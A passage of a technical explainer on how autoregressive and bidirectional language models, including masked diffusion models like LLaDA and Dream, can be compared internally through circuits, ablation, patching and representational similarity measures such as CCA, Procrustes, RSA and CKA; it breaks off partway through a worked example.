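# How autoregressive and bidirectional language models carry out the same task internally, and how to read low similarity scores between them

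## Autoregressive and bidirectional language models, and the parts inside them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Autoregressive language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), predict each piece of a text from the pieces before it. Bidirectional language models, such as Google's BERT (2018), fill in hidden pieces using the text on both sides. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models. Bidirectional models remain common in search and classification. Since 2025, a newer family of bidirectional models has also become good at writing text.

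Autoregressive and bidirectional models have some abilities in common. After "1, 2, 3", GPT-2 tends to predict "4", and a BERT-type model can do the same if a blank follows the "3". They may still reach that answer by different internal steps. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the internals of several pairs of models on number sequences like this one. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had an alignment score of 0.77, the lowest of any pair in the study. Interpreting this score requires knowing what the models consist of, what their training rewards and how one model can be derived from another.

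### Tokens, layers and components

GPT-2, BERT and the newer models discussed here are all transformers and share most of their anatomy. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments, numerals or punctuation marks. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in both the smallest GPT-2 and the standard BERT. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. The notes *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) write the process as:

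$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1})$$

Here $t$ stands for the input tokens, $W_E$ for the table of token vectors, $h$ for the layer's attention heads and $m$ for its MLP. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The equations leave out a rescaling step, which GPT-2 applies before each block and BERT applies after each addition.

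Attention heads move information between positions. For each position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and then combines them:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The queries and keys determine where the head draws information from, and the values, together with the output matrix $W_O$, determine what it copies across. One head in GPT-2, for example, carries information about the numerals in a sequence to the final position, where the model needs it for the prediction. An MLP block works on each position separately and moves nothing between them.

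Later comparisons match up attention heads and MLP blocks. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. BERT has the same layout. DistilBERT has 6 layers, so it has half as many components.

### What each position can draw on

On paper, then, GPT-2 and BERT look much alike. The main difference lies in the attention mask, a rule about which positions a head may draw on. GPT-2 has a causal mask, which sets the weight $a_{ij}$ to zero whenever position $j$ comes after position $i$. BERT has no such restriction. Take the sentence "Birds eat seeds in winter", treating each word as one token and hiding "seeds" from the bidirectional model:

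| Position | Autoregressive model draws on | Bidirectional model draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birds | Birds, eat, (blank), in, winter |
| 2 | Birds, eat | Birds, eat, (blank), in, winter |
| 3 | Birds, eat, seeds | Birds, eat, (blank), in, winter |
| 4 | Birds, eat, seeds, in | Birds, eat, (blank), in, winter |
| 5 | Birds, eat, seeds, in, winter | Birds, eat, (blank), in, winter |

Each mask goes with its own training objective. An autoregressive model learns to predict the next token, so its loss over a text of $L$ tokens is:

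$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}\right)$$

The model has to predict "seeds" from the vector at position 2, which holds information about "Birds eat". Without the causal mask, it could just copy the answer from position 3.

A bidirectional model has to recover tokens that the training procedure has replaced with a special blank token. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained their model LLaDA with this loss:

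$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in B} \log p_\theta\left(x^i \mid \tilde{x}\right)\right]$$

The procedure draws a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, then blanks out each token of the clean text $x$ with probability $t$, which gives the damaged text $\tilde{x}$. The sum runs only over $B$, the set of blank positions, and the factor $1/t$ compensates for texts with few blanks. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts and random draws. BERT also learns to fill in blanks, but with a fixed share of tokens hidden, about 15 percent. Varying the share trains the model on everything from one missing token to a completely blank text. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of whole texts, which makes the model a proper generative model of text.

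Any comparison of internals has to account for two differences. An autoregressive model prepares its prediction at the token before the missing one, while a model like BERT or LLaDA prepares it at the blank itself. GPT-2 also starts from the vector of a real token, whereas a masked model starts from the same uninformative vector at every blank. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) found that this second difference changes how small masked models look up repeated text. Their attention heads must first bring information from neighbouring tokens into the blank's position before the model can search for a match.

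### From BERT to masked diffusion models

BERT belongs to the older kind of bidirectional model. It analyses text well but can't easily write it, so most developers moved to autoregressive models. Even so, *SEQ VS SEQ* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that people downloaded the standard BERT 90 million times from one model-sharing site in March 2025.

Today's large bidirectional models are mostly masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. LLaDA starts from a prompt followed by a fully blank answer. It predicts all the blanks at once, keeps some of the predictions, turns the rest (typically the least confident) back into blanks, and repeats until none remain. It has 8 billion parameters, was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and performed about as well as Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. *Improved Large Language Diffusion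 Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, iLLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Alibaba's autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction training, it trailed Qwen2.5 7B by 67.1 to 77.1 on a partly different set of benchmarks. Researchers can now compare bidirectional and autoregressive models of similar size and roughly similar ability, which they could not do when BERT was the main bidirectional example.

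Many other diffusion models are converted from autoregressive ones. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built Dream by training the finished weights of Qwen2.5 7B on a further 580 billion tokens to fill in blanks. They kept Qwen2.5's method of predicting each token from the position before it, to disturb the inherited weights as little as possible. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) applied conversion to models of up to 100 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a conversion of Gemma 4 that is bidirectional only within the block of 256 tokens it is currently writing. This diffusion model is not strictly a masked one, because it corrects random wrong tokens instead of filling in blanks.

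Commercial systems have followed, including Mercury 3, which Inception released in October 2026. It generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026). But studying a model's internals requires access to its weights, so this research relies on open models such as LLaDA and Dream.

### Circuits, and how researchers test them

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers first need a number for the behaviour, and the usual choice is the logit difference:

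$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In the number task, the right token is the next numeral and the wrong one is the last numeral in the prompt. After "1, 2, 3", the measure is the logit of "4" minus the logit of "3". A difference of $x$ means the model gives the right token $e^x$ times the probability of the wrong one, so at zero the two are equally likely. The measure covers only these two tokens, so a high value does not guarantee that "4" is the model's top choice.

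Ablation means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value, often its average over unrelated or scrambled prompts, and running the model again. Haskins and Adams ablated GPT-2's components one by one and kept those whose ablation cut the logit difference by at least 20 percent. When they ablated this whole circuit at once, the logit difference fell from 6.12 to −0.28. This means the right numeral went from being about 450 times as probable as the wrong one to about three quarters as probable.

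That collapse is not very informative alone, since removing enough parts would break any model. But when everything except the circuit was ablated, the logit difference fell by only 19 percent, to roughly 5, so the circuit alone preserves most of the behaviour. Which parts count as the circuit, and therefore how large it is, still depends on the 20 percent threshold.

Activation patching restores information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, here one with the numerals in random order, and replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the logit difference recovers, that component carries information the task needs. When Haskins and Adams patched the attention heads in layer 4 of GPT-2 at the positions of the numerals,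 the logit difference rose by 0.41, which multiplies the odds of the right token over the wrong one by about 1.5. Researchers use ablation to test whether the behaviour depends on a component, and patching to measure how much of the behaviour its activations can restore. Both methods also work on bidirectional models.

### Distillation and independent pairs

DistilBERT and its counterpart DistilGPT2 are products of distillation, a way of compressing a model. A small student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. For each training text the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student's loss measures how far its own probabilities are from these:

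$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student}}(x)\right)\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The temperature $T$ flattens both distributions, so that the student also learns which wrong answers have relatively high probability under the teacher. This target carries much more information than the single correct token used in ordinary training, but it constrains only the student's outputs, which the student can still compute differently from the teacher.

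A teacher-student pair thus has a direct reason to end up similar internally. Some students also start from the teacher's weights, which is a second reason. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, for instance, began as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with half of its 32 layers removed, and was then distilled from the original. In an independent pair, neither model was trained to match the other or started from the other's weights, so any similarity has to come from what they share anyway, such as the transformer design, the statistics of language and the demands of the task.

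Starting weights seem to matter a good deal even without distillation. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much the activations change from one layer to the next. Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's, despite hundreds of billions of tokens of diffusion training, while LLaDA's looked quite different. Dream also copies Qwen2.5's dimensions and number of layers, so the weights may not explain all of the resemblance. Either way, Dream and Qwen2.5 are not independent, so a high similarity between them would be weak evidence about whether separately trained models converge.

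The pairs that matter most for the comparison relate as follows:

| Pair | Attention | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | both causal | teacher and student |
| BERT and DistilBERT | both bidirectional | teacher and student |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream | causal and bidirectional | Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaDA | causal and bidirectional | independent |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT | causal and bidirectional | independent |

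Independent pairs vary in how closely the two models match. GPT-2 and DistilBERT differ in attention mask and objective, but also in depth, tokenizer and training text (web pages for GPT-2, Wikipedia and books for DistilBERT), so a difference between their internals could come from any of these. Two projects have removed most of this ambiguity by training pairs that differ only in mask and objective. Catruna and Radoi trained very small models, with one to three layers and no MLPs. Weller and colleagues trained Ettin, a suite of pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each Ettin pair were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, with small adjustments such as the share of hidden tokens.

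## When two models count as doing the same task

Using a pair such as Ettin removes many differences between the models, but comparing them still requires a definition of "the same". Researchers use the word in at least four senses, and two models can match in one sense without matching in the next. Two models have the same outputs if they give the same answers to the same inputs. They share an algorithm if they reach those answers by the same steps, even if different parts of the network carry them out. They share a circuit if matching components, connected in matching ways, carry out the task. They share a representation if their activations arrange the inputs in the same way.

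### Outputs, algorithms, circuits and representations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built models that produce the same outputs with different algorithms. The models decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One type of algorithm sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The other looks for duplicates, because a list of ten without duplicates must contain every number. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six algorithms of these two types as small transformers and made 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate, so it would be hard to tell them apart by their answers alone.

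Models can also share an algorithm but have different circuits. In indirect object identification, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". Earlier research that Sun and Toneva cite found that Pythia language models of every size solve this task the same way, but the larger ones use more components. GPT-2 also solves the task, but with a different circuit from Pythia's.

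A circuit can stay the same while the representation changes. Sun and Toneva made variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit. The circuit still produces the answer, but the activations of a whole layer change because they include the output of the altered components. The alignment score of 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT comes from comparing components and their activations, so two models could score low and still follow the same algorithm.

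### The clock and the pizza

Whether two networks share an algorithm can be hard to settle even for very simple tasks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their clock had 59 numbers instead of twelve. During training, the networks arranged the numbers around circles:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

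Here $E_a$ is the position of the number $a$, and the whole number $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. A network typically uses several circles with different values of $k$.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, $a$ and $b$. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention can do.

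In the "pizza" algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two inputs:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8 all lie on the line through the centre that points halfway between 12 and 1. Each pair adds up to 1 on the clock. The network can therefore get the answer from the slice of the pizza in which the midpoint falls. This takes only absolute values, which an MLP computes easily. The method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks make up for this by combining circles. One pizza network was 32.8 percent accurate when Zhong and colleagues left it a single circle, and 91.4 percent accurate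 with three.

The pizza formula for the logits is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the right answer gets a lower logit when the inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. In a network with fixed, uniform attention, this formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits on each circle, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the logits respond to small changes in each input. The similarity was 0.99 in the uniform-attention network, as the pizza algorithm predicts, and 0.33 in a network with ordinary attention. They concluded that the two networks had learned different algorithms from the same data.

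McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that clock and pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, the "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". The ordinary theorem splits a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks do something similar but less exact. The neurons tuned to one circle narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several circles singles out the right one. On this view, clock and pizza are like two programs that use the same search method and differ only in how they store their data.

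Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed what the clock networks compute. They found that the inputs to the MLP's neurons form the same flat disc in clock and pizza networks, including networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation among the neurons tuned to one circle. Across 703 trained models, neurons in the two kinds of network responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers. A design that received its two inputs side by side learned a doughnut-shaped arrangement instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family, because flattening the doughnut in the right way produces the disc.

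The two replies share several authors, and researchers have not settled on whether to call clock and pizza one algorithm or two. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, still describes them as separate but notes the proposed unification. The disagreement is partly factual and partly about how much detail the description of an algorithm should include. If the description is coarse enough, any two models that continue "1, 2, 3" correctly share an algorithm. For this reason, Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail.

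### Matching the prompt, the blank and the tokens

Language models add a further difficulty, because autoregressive and bidirectional models learn to estimate different probabilities:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ means the tokens before $x_t$, and $x_{\setminus t}$ means every token except $x_t$. A bidirectional model receives $x_{\setminus t}$ when only $x_t$ is masked. Because the two kinds of model receive different context, even perfect ones would often make different predictions for the same position in the same text.

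Haskins and Adams defined the number task as next-token prediction, which suits GPT-2. Their prompts contain filler words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and stop where the next numeral belongs. GPT-2 can process these prompts unchanged, but a BERT-type model also needs a blank, written [MASK], and the researcher has to decide what follows it. Passages usually end in punctuation, so the model may fill a blank at the very end with a full stop instead of a numeral. Adding a full stop after the blank prevents this, but it gives the bidirectional model a token that GPT-2 never receives.

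Either way, the bidirectional model is working in conditions unlike most of its training. Most of the blanks in BERT's training had text on both sides, while LLaDA also trained on texts that were almost entirely blank. The effects of a training objective are hard to reverse later. Weller and colleagues took fully trained Ettin models and trained them on the opposite objective for up to 50 billion more tokens. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model converted this way still did worse than a 400-million-parameter model that had been bidirectional from the start.

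Different tokenizers also make it harder to give two models the same task. A name or number may be one token for GPT-2 and two for DistilBERT. An autoregressive model generates the extra token in another step, but a bidirectional model needs another blank in its input, and the number of blanks reveals how many tokens the answer has.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoided tokenizer differences within each pair by comparing autoregressive models with masked diffusion models made from them. The pairs were Qwen2.5 7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2 7B with DiffuLLaMA. Some of their precautions would also work for models trained independently of each other. When they corrupted a prompt to trace a circuit, they made the same change for both models, such as replacing 1352 with 1301 in a question about years. For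 the diffusion model, they also kept the blanks and the number of generation steps fixed, so that the effect of changing the question wouldn't be mixed up with the effect of changing the mask.

### The entropy-gap test

Tasks differ in how much the text to the right of the answer matters. Kong and colleagues sorted their tasks by an entropy gap:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

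Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty about the token. If eight tokens fit the left context equally well, the entropy is 3 bits. If the rest of the text narrows them down to two, the entropy falls to 1 bit and the gap is 2 bits. A positive gap marks a task that needs both sides, and a zero or negative gap marks one for which the left context is enough. Kong and colleagues computed the gaps with Dream, and LLaDA produced the same grouping:

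| Task | Example | Gap | Context needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | John and Mary are in a shop, and John gives a toy to … (Mary) | Zero or negative | Left |
| Greater-than | A film came out in 1975 and became popular in … (a later year) | Zero or negative | Left |
| Countdown | Make 24 from 4, 6 and 8: 6 * (8 − 4) | Positive | Both sides |
| Semantic infilling | The chef chopped the … and added them to the soup | Positive | Both sides |

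The gap between the two entropies depends on the template as well as the task. In the template for indirect object identification, the missing name comes last, so both entropies have the same context and the gap should be zero by construction. If the template had more text after the name, the gap might not be zero.

A positive gap also means something different in Countdown than in infilling, because the text on the right is the rest of the answer in Countdown but part of the prompt in infilling. The solution above, 6 * (8 − 4), could also be written as (8 − 4) * 6, starting with a bracket, but seeing "… * (8 − 4)" is enough to tell that the first token is 6. A diffusion model starts with the whole expression blank, so it doesn't have this help at first. Its advantage is that it can fill in the expression in any order and use later tokens to choose earlier ones.

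The test also uses only the sign of the gap, so a task with a gap just above zero is treated the same as one with a much larger gap. Still, the grouping seems useful, because computation in the converted models shifted furthest towards the early layers on the two tasks with a positive gap.

### Comparing only where both models succeed

If one model solves a task and the other guesses, a difference between their internals may reflect only the difference in skill. Kong and colleagues therefore tested both models in each pair on the full set of examples, kept the examples that both solved, and drew 500 of them for the circuit analysis.

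| Task | Pair | Autoregressive accuracy | Diffusion accuracy | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 95.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 97.2% | 87.6% | 84.9% |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 96.2% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 94.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 23.6% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
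| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 25.3% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen2.5 and Dream | 63.2% | 75.3% | 51.3% |
| | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 64.0% | 69.5% | 51.1% |

This rule makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes many of the problems in the harder tasks. Dream solved about 1,190 of the 2,500 Countdown problems, and Qwen2.5 also solved only 507 of these, so the analysis excludes more than half of Dream's successes. If Dream has a special method for the problems that only it solved, the comparison would miss it. The rule also excludes all failures, which could show where a method breaks down. Kong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the shared successes for this reason.

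Success on a task also doesn't guarantee that a model uses the same mechanism for every example. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another variant of the same task, always within a single model. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must name the object in a given box. A circuit found in Qwen2.5 on questions about the first object on the list recovered 93 percent of the model's logit difference on those questions, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth object.

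Combining examples from different tasks can hide differences in mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions, they found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that recovered 92 percent of the logit difference on addition and 70 percent on the boxes. The circuits they found on each task separately did badly on the other. A circuit that works well on average may therefore combine two mechanisms. This matters for bidirectional models because adding a blank or a full stop also changes the prompt, and even the same model may process the prompt differently with and without the addition.

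### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of an autoregressive and a bidirectional model on the same task should meet these conditions:

- The researchers say which kind of sameness they are testing. If they claim that two models share an algorithm, they also say how detailed their description of it is.
- Both models receive the same text around the answer. If the bidirectional model gets extra text on the right, the researchers measure how much it helps, for example with the entropy gap.
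- The right answer and the wrong answer in the logit difference are single tokens in both vocabularies. Rai and colleagues applied a similar rule to the numbers in their addition task.
- The blanks stay in the same places when the researchers corrupt a prompt. The researchers read each model's prediction at the position where that model prepares it.
- Both models can do the task, a condition that DistilBERT's weak performance on number sequences puts in doubt. The main comparison uses examples that both models solve, and a separate one covers those that only one of them solves.
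- The researchers measure how much a change of wording alters the circuit within one model. A difference between two models is hard to attribute to their architecture if rewording the prompt produces one just as large.

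## Measuring the similarity of two sets of activations

Suppose a researcher runs two models on 500 prompts that meet these conditions. At one layer of each model, the researcher records one vector of activations per prompt and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix. The two resulting representations are $X$, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and $Y$, with $n$ rows and $q$ columns, where $n$ is 500. Row 17 of each matrix belongs to the same prompt, but the columns have no such correspondence. Their number can differ, as it does between GPT-2 (768) and Qwen2.5 7B (3,584). Even when the number is the same, as with GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which both have 768, column 1 of one model has no particular relation to column 1 of the other.

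The most obvious approach, taking the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors for the same prompt, is not a valid way to measure their similarity. If we copy GPT-2, reorder its activation dimensions and rearrange its weights to match, the copy gives exactly the same outputs as the original. But if a vector is (1, 0) in the original and (0, 1) in the copy, the cosine between them is 0, as it would be for unrelated vectors. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) attribute this problem to the lack of a shared coordinate system, without which there is nothing to correlate.

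Similarity measures handle the lack of matching columns in two ways. Some look for the transformation that best maps one matrix onto the other. Others compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another, which doesn't require matching columns.

### What a measure should ignore

Every measure treats some changes to a representation as irrelevant. These are its invariances, and they largely determine what a score means. Three kinds of change matter most:

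- A rotation or reflection turns the whole cloud of points without altering any distance. Reordering the columns is a special case.
- A change of overall scale multiplies every number by the same factor.
- An invertible linear transformation can also stretch, squash or shear the cloud, as long as it doesn't flatten any direction completely.

There is a good argument for ignoring all three. The next layer of a network multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the activations, the weights can undo the change:

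$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues against requiring a similarity score to stay the same whenever a linear transformation of the activations leaves the network's output unchanged. One of its two reasons is mathematical. If a representation has at least as many columns as there are inputs, a suitable linear transformation can turn it into almost any other, so a measure that ignores such transformations gives every pair the same score. With 500 prompts and 768 columns, it would rate a trained model and a random one as identical.

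Their other reason is that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Kornblith and colleagues also found that image networks trained from different random starting weights had similar directions of largest variation. A measure that ignores stretching discards this information, so they recommended ignoring rotation and overall scale but not stretching.

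### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

All the formulas below assume that the researcher has subtracted each column's mean. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the sums it has already found, and so on:

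$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X,\, w_Y} \mathrm{corr}(Xw_X,\ Yw_Y), \qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i \quad (p \le q)$$

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, so it measures only whether the same information is linearly available in both representations. A direction with a millionth of the variance counts as much as the direction with the most, so noise can have a large effect on the score.

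Two variants are meant to limit this effect. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to its largest principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and then applies ordinary CCA to those components. Stretching the activations leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if it doesn't change which components are kept.

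Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of $X$:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle Xw_X^{i},\ x_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $x_j$ is column $j$ of $X$. Because the weights come from $X$ alone, swapping the two models can change the score. The weights also depend on the individual columns, so rotating $X$ can change the score too.

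### Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. After scaling both matrices to the same overall size, it finds the rotation $Q$ that brings $X$ closest to $Y$ and measures the remaining gap:

$$d_P(X,Y) = \min_{Q} \|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*}\,, \qquad \|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance runs from 0, when a rotation makes the two sets of activations identical, to $\sqrt{2}$, when they have nothing in common. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) explain in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that the best rotation can be computed directly as $UV^\top$, where $X^\top Y = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition.

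Two matrices must have the same number of columns before one can be rotated onto the other. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. Khaous and Wisniewski instead project both representations to a common number of dimensions, which the researcher has to choose.

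The Procrustes distance ignores rotation and, because of the scaling step, overall size, but it is sensitive to any change in the shape of the cloud of activations. Linear predictivity is looser. It allows any linear map in place of the rotation and measures how well one model's activations predict the other's.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with measurements of quite different kinds. It doesn't map one matrix onto the other. For each model separately, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances:

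$$D^X_{ij} = \mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\left(D^X_{ij},\ D^Y_{ij}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. For 500 prompts, each list has 124,750 distances, one for each pair of prompts. The score rises if "1, 2, 3" is close to "2, 3, 4" and far from "10, 20, 30" in both models.

RSA requires choosing a distance and a type of correlation. With Euclidean distance, rotating the activations or changing their overall scale does not affect the score. If the distance is one minus the correlation between two rows, rotations can change the score slightly. Using Spearman's rank correlation also makes the score insensitive to any change that keeps the distances in the same order, whereas with Pearson's correlation such a change can affect the score. Wu and colleagues used Pearson's, and *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large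 Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) used Spearman's, so their RSA scores are not directly comparable.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is probably the most common measure in this field. Its linear version, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, is:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\ \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The numerator, though written in terms of columns, equals the sum of products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which are each model's table of dot products between inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is close to RSA with dot products in place of distances. It works for any two widths and ranges from 0 to 1. A nonlinear version uses a kernel that emphasises nearby inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues found that it gave similar results to the linear version in most of their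 experiments.

Rewriting CKA in terms of principal components makes its main property visible:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

The vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the normalised principal components of $X$ and $Y$, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to their variances. Setting all the variances equal turns CKA into a version of CCA that uses squared correlations. CKA thus ignores rotation and overall scale, and gives most of its weight to the directions with the largest variance.

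### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual nearest neighbours measures only local agreement. For each input, the researcher finds the $k$ inputs closest to it in each model and counts how many appear in both sets. The score, as *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) defines it, is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{MNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{s_i}{k}$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of inputs that are among the $k$ nearest to input $i$ in both models. Researchers usually measure nearness by the cosine similarity between activations within each model. The score changes only when an input joins or leaves the $k$ nearest to another, so it isn't affected by rotating the activations, rescaling them all equally, or moving inputs that remain far apart.

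*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) used a variant, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either set. If two models share 5 of their 10 neighbours, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.33, because the two sets contain 15 different inputs. Two papers can therefore report different numbers for the same amount of agreement.

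### A worked example

A small example shows how far apart the measures can be. Take four inputs and two columns, and let $Y$ be $X$ with its first column multiplied by 10:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1\\ 10 & -1\\ -10 & 1\\ -10 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

Nothing is lost, since dividing by 10 recovers $X$ exactly. Each column of $Y$ correlates perfectly with the same column of $X$, so CCA gives 1. For CKA, the three products are:

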